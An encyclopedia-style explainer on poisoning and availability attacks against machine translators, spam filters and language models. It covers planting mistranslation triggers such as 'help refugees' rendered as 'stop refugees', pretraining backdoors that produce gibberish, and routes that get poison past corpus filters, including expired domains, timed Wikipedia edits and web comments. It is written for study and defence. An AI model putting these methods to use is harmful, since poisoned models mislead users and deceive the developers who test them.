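# Integrity and availability attacks on machine translation and text classifiers

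## What integrity and availability attacks on text models are

Machine translators, spam filters and other text models learn from example text, much of which comes from people the developer has never met. An attacker can tamper with the text a model learns from or the text it later processes. An integrity attack uses either method to make the model produce a specific wrong output on inputs the attacker selects, while it works normally on everything else. An availability attack makes the model broadly useless by spoiling its outputs or by making it slow or expensive to run. Both terms come from computer security, whose third standard category, the leaking of private information, is a separate subject.

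In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) attacked the integrity of a German-to-English translator by planting false sentence pairs in its training data. The translator then translated the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees". It still translated "help" and "refugees" correctly in sentences that contained only one of them, so a casual check would have found nothing wrong. The classic attack on availability is described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008). They took control of 1% of the training messages of SpamBayes, a popular email filter, and made it misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have done better to switch it off.

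### How translators and classifiers learn

A neural translation model has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to produce the target sentence one piece at a time. The pieces are usually subword tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 types in the main experiments of Xu and colleagues). The model can therefore process a name that never occurred in training as a sequence of fragments.

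The training set is a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, until the paired translation of each source sentence is as probable as possible. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, that means minimising the loss

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\log P(y\mid x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x;\theta).$$

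This formula doesn't measure whether the translation is right. A pair that translates "help" as "stop" affects the parameters in the same way as a correct one. Developers also can't read everything they train on. Xu and colleagues used about 197,000 sentence pairs for their small systems and 30 million for their production-scale ones. Developers collect pairs in such numbers largely from the web.

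Parallel text is scarce compared with text in a single language, so developers supplement it with back-translation. They take a monolingual corpus in the target language, translate it with a second model that works in the reverse direction, and add the resulting pairs to the parallel corpus. For a German-to-English translator, people wrote the English half of each added pair, and the German half is machine output. The technique raises accuracy substantially and top competition systems use it, according to Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *Putting words into the system's mouth*. It also lets outsiders influence the translator, because whoever writes the monolingual text writes sentences that the translator will learn to output, without having to supply a translation.

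A text classifier has a smaller job, which is to assign one of a few labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the usual recipe. Out of a family of possible classifiers $f$, training picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\ell(y,f(x)) + \lambda\rho(f),$$

where the sum adds up the errors on the labelled training texts, $\rho(f)$ penalises complicated classifiers so that training does not simply memorise its data, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The recipe rests on an assumption that future texts will resemble the training texts. An attacker who controls some of either can break it.

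The same large language model can both translate a sentence and classify it once trained. Developers pre-train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of web text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a smaller, more selective dataset. Smaller translators and classifiers often go through both stages too. Each stage has its own data, and an attacker may be able to reach one dataset but not the other.

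### What the two words have meant

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to misperform and "produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective". It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other people's "timely and reliable access to" the system's services. Both definitions are for predictive systems, such as classifiers, and the report's index reuses the two headings for generative systems.

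Access can fail because a model's outputs are wrong or meaningless so often that nobody can use it. It can also fail because outputs, even good ones, arrive late or take too much computing power to produce. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "energy-latency attacks" for attacks on time and power. An input built to maximise a model's running time or energy use is called a sponge input. A model can suffer either kind of damage without the other. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client. The client can test the model before accepting it, so a drop in accuracy would give the contractor away, but a model that is only slower could pass.

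Older papers use these terms differently. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three independent axes: whether the attacker influences training, whether the attack violates integrity or availability, and whether it targets one particular input or a broad class of inputs. They wrote about security filters, so an integrity violation meant letting hostile material through (a false negative), and an availability violation usually meant blocking harmless material (a false positive). Under this scheme, an availability attack can be targeted. Nelson and colleagues described one in which a contractor trains a company's spam filter to block rival contractors' bids while other mail still arrives.

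This works for filters but is hard to extend. Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to classifiers with two labels, and a translator has no false positives because it has no positive class. Later authors have mostly made an attack's breadth part of the definitions. Cinà and colleagues, for instance, use "availability" for indiscriminate poisoning and "integrity" for poisoning that affects particular samples or needs a trigger.

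Researchers who work on images use "availability attack" much more narrowly. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reserves the term for imperceptible changes to existing training images, usually all of them. If the attacker may add new examples, or alter old ones without limit, the paper calls it indiscriminate data poisoning instead. The attacker in this setting is the owner of the data, who wants to publish pictures without letting strangers train on them. The altered pictures are also called unlearnable examples, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still treats that term and "availability attacks" as synonyms. Yu and Sakuma report that earlier versions of the method weaken markedly once as little as 20% of the training set is clean, and their own version is meant to fix this. Text has no direct counterpart to an invisible change in a pixel, so the wider sense of "availability",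 which covers any broad damage, suits translators and text classifiers better.

### Classing an attack by its effect

Because usage varies so much, the most workable rule is to classify an attack by its effect. An attack is on integrity if the model gives the attacker's wrong output on chosen inputs and behaves normally elsewhere, and on availability if the model becomes broadly useless. The classification is the same whether the harm came through the training data or an altered input, and whatever the attack's inventors called it. The filter that blocks rival bids is therefore an integrity case, because it gives chosen messages a chosen wrong label and handles other mail normally.

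Backdoors that produce gibberish are awkward to classify. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted one that makes a language model produce nonsense. They called it a denial-of-service attack, which suggests an attack on availability. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reused both the attack and the name. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, the poisoned models' text was indistinguishable from that of clean models on their measure of gibberish, so the model still works for anyone who doesn't type the trigger. Judged by its effect, this is an integrity attack in which the attacker's chosen output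 is nonsense. This fits the index of Vassilev and colleagues, which lists backdoor poisoning only under integrity.

But whether a backdoor counts as an integrity or an availability attack depends on how often its trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues imagine a publisher who puts the trigger on its own web pages, so that a model that retrieves one of those pages while answering a question produces only gibberish. The service has failed for a user whose questions keep leading to that publisher. If the trigger were an everyday word, the same backdoor would ruin the model for everybody, which would make it an availability attack even though the mechanism is the same. An attack's effect therefore has to be judged on the inputs that the model ordinarily receives.

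*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2020) describes two attacks on image classifiers and presents both as availability poisoning. One pushes every image into a single class chosen by the attacker, and the other ruins one class and spares the rest. In the paper's example of a military classifier, a model that answers "missile" to everything is useless, which is an availability failure even though the attacker picked the answer. If the model fails only on missiles, the error is selective and routine testing may miss it, which is what an integrity attacker wants. With only two or three classes, ruining one would ruin much of the model, and the distinction between integrity and availability attacks would be one of degree.

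### Routes and attackers

Poisoning corrupts training data, and the damage stays in the parameters until somebody retrains or repairs the model. An inference-time attack leaves the parameters alone and corrupts an input to a trained model. Either type of attack can harm integrity or availability. At inference time, for example, a spammer who respells words until a message gets past a filter attacks integrity, and someone who floods a translation service with sponge inputs attacks availability.

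Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs, because the attacker has to put the trigger in both. In text, however, the trigger can be an ordinary phrase such as "help refugees" that members of the public type on their own, so the attacker has nothing left to do after training.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the white-box case mainly to learn the worst attack a defence might face. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker knows more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one.

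In poisoning research, "black-box" covers attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The attacker in the work of Xu and colleagues can see neither the model nor its training set and can only publish web pages in the hope that a developer's crawler will collect them. Cinà and colleagues observe that most black-box poisoning up to 2022 relied instead on a surrogate model. The attacker gathers similar data, trains the surrogate on it, designs the poison with full knowledge of the surrogate, and expects it to work on the real target. That attacker needs to know a good deal more than one who only publishes web pages.

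### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let $D$ be the clean training set, $D_p$ the poison, and $L(S;\theta)$ the average loss on a set of examples $S$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The developer, unaware of the poison, trains on everything:

$$\theta^*(D\cup D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D\cup D_p;\theta).$$

The attacker cannot set $\theta^*$ directly. All the attacker can do is choose $D_p$ and anticipate how training will respond, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat it as a game in which a leader moves and a follower makes the best reply. An attacker who wants to destroy availability looks for the poison that raises the loss on all test data:

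$$\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{test}};\,\theta^*(D\cup D_p)\big).$$

For integrity, let $D_{\text{adv}}$ be a set of chosen inputs, each paired with the wrong output that the attacker wants. In the form that Cinà and colleagues give, the attacker solves

$$\min_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{\text{test}};\,\theta^*(D\cup D_p)\big) + L\big(D_{\text{adv}};\,\theta^*(D\cup D_p)\big).$$

The second term makes the chosen errors likely, while the first keeps the model performing well on everything else so the attack stays hidden. For a backdoor, every input in $D_{\text{adv}}$ contains the trigger. Attackers seldom have the real test data, so in practice they use a separate sample of similar data in place of $D_{\text{test}}$.

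Solving either problem exactly is expensive. To improve a poison example by calculation, the attacker needs to know how the finished model would shift if the example changed, and the chain rule shows where the cost lies:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D_p}.$$

The last factor is the hard one, because $\theta^*$ is the outcome of an entire training run.

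Availability attacks are also harder because training lowers the loss on clean data, while the attacker wants the loss on data of the same kind to rise. Cinà and colleagues point out that the inner and outer problems therefore conflict. An integrity attacker mostly avoids this conflict, because if a few training pairs contain the wrong output, ordinary training will lower the loss on it. Xu and colleagues needed no optimization to make their poison instances, the training examples that teach the wrong translation. They copied clean instances, which translate the trigger correctly, and swapped in the bad translation. They call the word that makes it bad ("stop", in the refugee example) the toxin. The main obstacle to such an attack is the supply of clean instances of the same trigger. Availability attacks took more effort and achieved less. Cinà and colleagues, whose survey deals mostly with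 images, thought it unclear in 2022 whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep neural networks in practical settings.

Yu and Sakuma's narrow usage corresponds to a different inner problem. In its standard form, given by Lu and colleagues, the developer trains only on $D_p$, a perturbed copy of the whole training set, with no clean data to counteract the perturbations.

### Success rate, BLEU and budget

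Attack success rate (ASR) measures how reliably the trigger works. If $T$ is a set of test inputs that all contain the trigger, then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } T \text{ that yield the attacker's output}}{|T|}.$$

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what counts as the attacker's output. Xu and colleagues accept only the exact malicious translation, so a garbled sentence that still slanders refugees would count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues count a response as gibberish when its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a second language model, exceeds 100. Souly and colleagues test another backdoor, which switches the output from English to German, by counting the switches. They also try phrases that resemble the trigger to see whether the backdoor fires when it shouldn't.

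An attack that damages all outputs has no trigger, so it has no ASR. Researchers instead measure the drop in clean performance, meaning accuracy or translation quality on ordinary test data. For integrity attacks, a smaller drop means the attack is harder to notice. Translation quality usually means BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation, typically one to four words long, also occur in a human reference translation. BLEU also penalizes output that is too short. Because researchers compute it over a whole test set, a model can mistranslate one rare phrase every time with almost no drop in its score.

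The poisoning budget is the amount of poison the attacker adds, either as a plain count $|D_p|$ or as a share of the clean training set:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|D_p|}{|D|}.$$

Xu and colleagues added 32 poison instances to about 200,000 sentence pairs, a budget of 0.016%. The same count can be a very different share of another dataset. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, which suggests that for this kind of attack the count is more informative than the share. The share also depends on the unit. Nelson and colleagues filled their attack emails with long lists of words, and when those emails made up 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset.

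## How poisoned text reaches the training data

An attacker who can only publish web pages has to get poisoned text past the software that turns pages into a parallel corpus. Bañón, Chen and colleagues describe one such pipeline in *ParaCrawl*, which runs on the open-source tool Bitextor. The fifth release of the ParaCrawl corpus contained 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other EU languages. Adding the German–English pairs to a standard training set raised a German-to-English translator's score from 31.2 to 34.0 BLEU, so developers have good reason to want such data.

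### From a web page to a sentence pair

The project first uses statistics from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find domains with enough text in both languages. For German and English, 19,616 domains had at least 100 kilobytes of suitable text. A crawler then downloads the pages, and an extractor strips out the formatting and identifies the language.

Document alignment then looks for pages on the same site that are translations of each other. Older versions of Bitextor use a bilingual dictionary and compare links, page structure and images. For its own releases, the project machine-translates the pages in one language and measures how much distinctive vocabulary they share with pages in the other. Sentence alignment pairs the sentences in the matched pages, again using a dictionary or a translation system.

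The output is mostly junk, so the next step is filtering. Filters often begin with simple rules that discard pairs with mismatched lengths or numbers, or text in the wrong language. A tool then scores the remaining pairs. ParaCrawl's tool, Bicleaner, computes word translation probabilities and language-model scores, according to *A Japanese-Chinese Parallel Corpus Using Crowdsourcing for Web Mining* (2024). It feeds them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to estimate whether the two sentences are translations of each other. ParaCrawl discarded every pair that scored below 0.7. Deduplication removes repeats, so an attacker who pastes one poisoned pair onto a thousand pages gains a single training example. The clean release kept 36.9 million of the 5.04 billion raw German–English pairs, less than 1%.

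All these steps test whether text is in the right language and whether two texts correspond, but not whether somebody wrote the text to do harm. Xu and colleagues point out that standard mining tools have no security component. A translation pair with "stop" in place of "help" still has the right length, the right languages and nearly all the right words.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer collection of 380 million sentence pairs, built with an adapted version of Bitextor. The pipeline drops pages whose code shows signs of machine translation, sites on a list of adult domains, and documents with low scores on a general measure of quality. These added filters make the data cleaner, but they don't detect malicious text either.

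### How much poison Bitextor let through

Xu and colleagues tested the pipeline with their refugee example. They downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages that the UN refugee agency had published in 2020. They made 144 poison instances, 48 in each of three length groups, from sentence pairs in a public news corpus. They tested one group at a time, adding each instance to a different pair of pages at the end of the first, middle or last paragraph.

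They then ran Bitextor with Bicleaner's threshold at 0.7. They call this threshold strict, though ParaCrawl used the same one for its public release. As a control, they repeated the run with clean instances in the same pages.

| Length of the English sentence | Poison instances extracted | Clean instances extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 20–30 words | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 50–97 words | 17.3% | 23.6% |
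| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

Bitextor also lost more than half of the clean instances, so ordinary failures of alignment and filtering probably account for most of the rejected poison. Swapping in the toxin lowered the share of instances that got through by only 7.1 percentage points on average. That is three or four instances in a group of 48, too few to say precisely how much the swap matters. An attacker wouldn't need a precise figure, because at the rate at which medium-length instances got through, about 67 planted pairs would yield the 32 that were enough to attack the small systems of Xu and colleagues, and one page can hold many pairs.

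The experiment began with pages the researchers had already downloaded, so it didn't test whether a crawler would find an attacker's site. Xu and colleagues think it would, because Common Crawl often archives blogs that anybody can open. They also borrowed professionally translated pages from a reputable organisation, and an attacker would have to produce pages that align as well as those do. The odds of success may differ in languages with less data.

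### Expired domains, timed edits and comments

Large language models learn from much bigger collections, which an attacker can poison in other ways. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies two that don't require the attacker to guess what a crawler will visit.

One attack exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content afresh. If a listed domain has expired, anybody can buy it and serve something new. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. These datasets pair images with captions, and the buyer of a domain controls only the images, so the result matters less for text models than its fame suggests. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of this attack against two such datasets and found none. After they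 warned the maintainers, those of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file.

Attackers can also poison training text through Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever was on each page when it was copied. Wikipedia's software copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict most copying times to within about half an hour. They estimated from records of past edits and reversions that well-timed edits could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits, and they expected that account bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. On English Wikipedia, 50% of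 reversions come within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put its share at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for language models. They asked instead what would happen to poison in the comment sections of ordinary websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. They replaced real comments in archived copies with poison and processed the pages as a developer would. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that a page ends up in the corpus with its poison intact is therefore

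$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to post comments on about 190,000 pages to place the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, which automated posting could manage. Pages with their ordinary comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time, so here too the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons other than the poison.

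The estimate probably overstates the attacker's access, because it treats every page with comments as open, although some platforms require an account to post. It also depends heavily on the developer's text extraction software. Burchell and colleagues set theirs to leave comments out, which should close this route almost entirely. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, fail for a similar reason, since the main content of the ads never appears in the extracted text.

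### Sites built to be scraped

Some propagandists already seem to be writing for web crawlers. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a French government agency exposed the network of more than 190 sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, calls it "almost certainly" an attempt to shape the output of language models. The propaganda is deliberate, but the evidence that it targets training data is circumstantial. That evidence consists of the network's huge output and site directories that make scraping easy.

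DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The Pravda pages alone don't show this, because developers filter Common Crawl before they train on it. DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, could complete an article from its first sentence. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't settle whether Pravda text is reaching models.

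Older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't recover anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Perhaps Meta filtered them out, or the model trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, mostly without their text, because the pages load it with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

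*TildeOpen LLM* also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false narratives in about a third of their responses. This isn't evidence of poisoned training data on its own, since a chatbot can get the same claims from a web search while answering.

The developers of TildeOpen responded by removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. They know of no earlier language model whose developers filtered out state propaganda. Their pipeline is unusual in checking for malicious text, but a list of domains can only catch known sources. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda narratives, many of which were on mainstream sites.

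### User reports, suggestions and borrowed models

Spam filters learn from incoming mail and from how users label it. The SpamBayes attack by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used the mail itself, but spammers have also manipulated the labels. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) gives a first-hand account from Google of advanced spam groups regularly marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. He counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is the clearest documented case of a deliberate attack on a text classifier's training data, but Bursztein doesn't say how far the filter moved, if it moved at all.

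Translation services have also taken suggestions from users, which may leave them open to poisoning, though the following case was never proven to be an attack. In August 2016, Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic name for Islamic State, as "Saudi Arabia". The Express Tribune's *Microsoft apologises after Bing translates 'Daesh' into 'Saudi Arabia'* (2016) reported calls for a boycott. Mamdouh Najjar, a senior Microsoft employee in Saudi Arabia, called it an "unintentional error". According to Middle East Eye, he said such a mistake could occur when more than 1,000 people submitted the same suggestion and the system took it as the preferred translation. That would fit an organised prank, but Najjar was describing how the error could have happened, and these reports give no evidence of who submitted what. Microsoft fixed the translation without explaining what it had done to prevent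 a repeat, according to Digital Journal.

Two other embarrassing translations show no sign of an attacker. Google apologised after Google Translate made a suggestion that critics said stereotyped Muslims as violent. The company told Newsweek that the service learns from millions of existing translations and from user queries, and called the result unintentional. Vikram Dendi of Microsoft traced a comical mistranslation in an older statistical system to badly aligned training data.

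Many developers start from a pretrained model that somebody else has published, which can also have been trained on poisoned text. Filtering their own data does not fix that model. Xu and colleagues found that attacks through the pretrained model failed against their translators if the developer later fine-tuned on clean data. An attacker can avoid that problem by poisoning the fine-tuning data.

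### Pollution without an attacker

Corpora for languages with little online text can be very poor even when nobody has attacked them. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked data for Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. One widely used collection has 8.7 million Lombard–English pairs, and 99 of the 100 they sampled were unusable. In a single-language corpus, 93% of the sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it short Wikipedia articles that bots had generated about towns and stations. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) reports that at least 29.8% of the Yiddish documents in mC4, a large multilingual web corpus, appear to be machine translations, and another 21.9% are in Hebrew.

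Wikipedia is often the main source for such languages, and it has the same problem. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition, he began by deleting almost everything in it, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models learn from these pages, and people can then use the models to write more of them.

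Estimates like these are rough. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a newer release of the collection that Burchell and colleagues describe, fluent speakers inspected samples in 23 languages. They found little text in the wrong language in most samples, though the "Bosnian" data was mostly Serbian. They agreed much less about what counts as unnatural text. One Czech annotator flagged 34% of documents and another flagged 1%. The Lombard data in HPLT 3.0 was far worse than the data for most of those languages, and only 12% of Signoroni and Rychlý's sample was correct.

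Nobody created this pollution to mislead a model, but it makes an attack easier. Where a corpus has few correct translations of a phrase, there is little to counteract poisoned ones, and a few dozen malicious pairs would be hard to notice among millions of bad ones. Small Wikipedias are also often easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could reach a larger share of articles in 22 of 35 other language editions than in English, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The median share across those editions was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

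## Targeted mistranslation through poisoned sentence pairs

An attacker who wants one phrase mistranslated needs sentence pairs that teach the error and still look like good translations. Dropping the phrase and its bad translation into random sentences would make incoherent pairs, which a filter might throw out. Xu and colleagues avoid this by copying clean instances and changing only the translation of the trigger $t$, from the correct $t^c$ to the malicious $t^m$:

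$$(\dots t \dots,\;\; \dots t^c \dots)\;\longrightarrow\;(\dots t \dots,\;\; \dots t^m \dots).$$

The German sentence in a poison instance is unaltered human writing, and the English sentence differs from a competent translation by one word. The toxin can replace a word, as in the refugee example, or add one, as when the German for "immigrants" is translated as "illegal immigrants". Xu and colleagues studied these two attacks most closely.

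The translation model has to learn each trigger as a small pattern rather than a fixed string. German has several words for "immigrant", and in a sentence about helping refugees the verb may come long after the noun. Xu and colleagues therefore listed the word forms from a dictionary and allowed other words between the noun and verb of the refugee trigger.

### Leaving other translations intact

The attacker also wants other translations to stay as good as before, so that the developer has no reason to look for a fault. Xu and colleagues checked this for the "immigrant" attack by measuring BLEU on three test sets. BLEU barely changed on a general test set, however much poison they added, and it tended to rise on sentences that contained the trigger and on 5,000 sentences that contained the word "illegal". The poison consists of real sentences about immigration with one word added, so it also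 serves as extra training data on the subject, and one wrong word lowers BLEU only slightly. A developer who judged data sources by whether they raised the score might well consider the poisoned source a good one.

### Translation collisions

Most phrases worth attacking already occur in the training data with correct translations. Xu and colleagues call the presence of both right and wrong translations of one trigger a translation collision. A crude calculation shows what to expect from it. Suppose a model could learn only one thing about the trigger, the probability $p$ of translating it maliciously. With $n_c$ clean instances and $n_p$ poison instances, training would minimise

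$$-\,n_p\log p \;-\; n_c\log(1-p),$$

and the minimum is at

$$p=\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_c}.$$

In real translators, the outcome depends on more than the ratio of poison to clean instances, and the malicious translation does not reliably start winning when poison becomes the majority.

For their main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained German-to-English translators on IWSLT2016, a set of about 197,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks. The set contained 33 clean instances of "immigrant" and none of "help refugees". They removed the 33 to control the number of clean instances. They searched much larger public corpora for clean instances of both phrases and found 15,296 for "immigrant" but only 256 for "help refugees". They kept all 256 for testing and made another 4,220 by machine-translating English sentences into German.

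The first experiments added poison instances and no clean ones, and repeatedly doubled the number of poison instances from 2 up to several thousand. This is the best case for an attacker, and corresponds to a phrase the translator has never seen, such as the name of a new disease or a rising politician. With 16 poison instances, 0.008% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 32, it succeeded at least 65% of the time, and with thousands it nearly always succeeded.

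The result for 16 poison instances must come from the "help refugees" attack. Its success rate rose fastest between 2 and 16 instances, while that of the "immigrant" attack rose fastest between 16 and 32. Xu and colleagues report that going from 16 to 32 instances multiplied the "immigrant" attack's success rate by more than five, so the rate at 16 must have been below 20%.

Clean instances made both attacks harder. With 16 of them in the training set, the "immigrant" attack needed about twice as much poison to reach an 80% success rate. The success rate approached zero when clean instances greatly outnumbered poison, and 100% when the reverse was true.

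Between these extremes, the absolute counts mattered as well as the ratio. Xu and colleagues tried equal numbers of each, first 16, then 128, then 1,024, and the success rate rose each time. They don't explain this. One plausible reason is that a model trained on only a few dozen examples of a phrase often fails to produce either translation properly, and their strict measure counts a garbled output as a failure. With more examples of both kinds, the model would learn the vocabulary, and some of the garbled outputs would become malicious ones.

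The results suggest that developers could defend a phrase by adding verified clean instances of it before anybody poisons it. But they have to guess which phrases an attacker will choose, and people have to check the added translations. That is feasible for a list of politicians, companies and ethnic groups, but not for a whole language. The attacker can also estimate how common a phrase is and publish more poisoned sentence pairs in response.

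### Rare triggers and rare toxins

Collisions make rare triggers the easiest to attack. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in translation models that handle six languages. In the poisoned language pair, Malay to Javanese, attacks succeeded 90.9% of the time on invented words, 84.3% on nouns, 60.2% on adjectives and 35.9% on numbers, such as "13" mistranslated as "73". Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on numbers succeed less often because numbers look the same in every language with a shared script, so the corpus is full of correct examples and the model has learned to copy them.

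Xu and colleagues also tested whether the attack depends on the particular words. They targeted ten names, including "Google" and "Leonardo da Vinci", adding a fake web address after the organisations and the word "fraud" before the people. With 32 poison instances per name, the attacks were generally effective on all ten. The researchers then kept "immigrant" as the trigger and tried five hostile toxins (such as "cheap" and "unskilled") and five flattering ones (such as "honest" and "courageous"). The flattering toxins worked about as well as the hostile ones, so a company could use the same method to plant praise for its own product.

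Toxins that were rare in the training data tended to succeed more often. Xu and colleagues think this is because the translator learns a rare word mostly from the poisoned examples, and so in the attacker's context. The evidence is too weak to support their claim that rarity is a good predictor of success. The correlation between a toxin's frequency and its success rate was −0.47, so frequency accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and with only ten toxins a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The evidence for rare triggers is much stronger, because the collision experiments varied the number of clean instances directly.

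An attacker can avoid collisions by choosing a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains. In *Data Poisoning Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation to Truncate Translation*, Li, Hu and Luo (2024) used rare, inconspicuous symbols to make a translator stop early. They inserted the symbol near the end of a source sentence and cut off the target sentence at the corresponding point. Translators trained on data that was 0.1% poisoned cut short more than 99% of sentences containing the symbol and lost less than 1 BLEU on normal text. The symbol's position controlled how much of the translation was missing.

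Li and colleagues explain the effect through translation entropy. For a source word $w$ with possible translations that have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, this is

$$TE(w) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is high for words with many equally likely translations, which translators tend to skip. On this account, the symbol raises the entropy of the words in the sentence. The paper also offers a simpler explanation that seems sufficient, which is that the model learns to treat the symbol as the end of the sentence. A practical weakness of this attack, unlike the one on "immigrant", is that hardly anybody types the symbol by accident, so the attacker has to get it into the text that the victim translates.

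### A system trained on 30 million pairs

Xu and colleagues tested the attack at a realistic scale by retraining the German-to-English system that had won WMT'19, a leading translation competition. They followed the winners' method but left out back-translated data. The training set had 29.6 million sentence pairs, including 6,356 clean instances of "immigrant" after they removed those that overlapped with their poison and test material.

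| Poison instances | Poison per 100 clean instances | ASR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 8 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 129 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

With 2,048 poison instances, about one for every three clean ones, the translator produced "illegal immigrants" in more than half of the test sentences. The simple formula above gives a probability of only 24%, and a translator that always chose the more likely translation would never have produced the malicious one. The discrepancy may arise because Xu and colleagues drew the poison and the test sentences from the same pool, so the poison may resemble the test sentences more closely than the 6,356 clean instances do. If so, the attack would be somewhat less effective on text from other sources. BLEU scores would not have revealed the attack,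 because they stayed within 0.4 points of the clean system's score throughout.

The attack also needed far more poisoned pairs than before. Xu and colleagues describe 4,096 instances as costly and estimate that an attacker might need dozens of web pages to hold them. Fewer than half of their planted pairs got through Bitextor, so the attacker would have to publish at least 8,500 different pairs, which may take more pages than they estimate.

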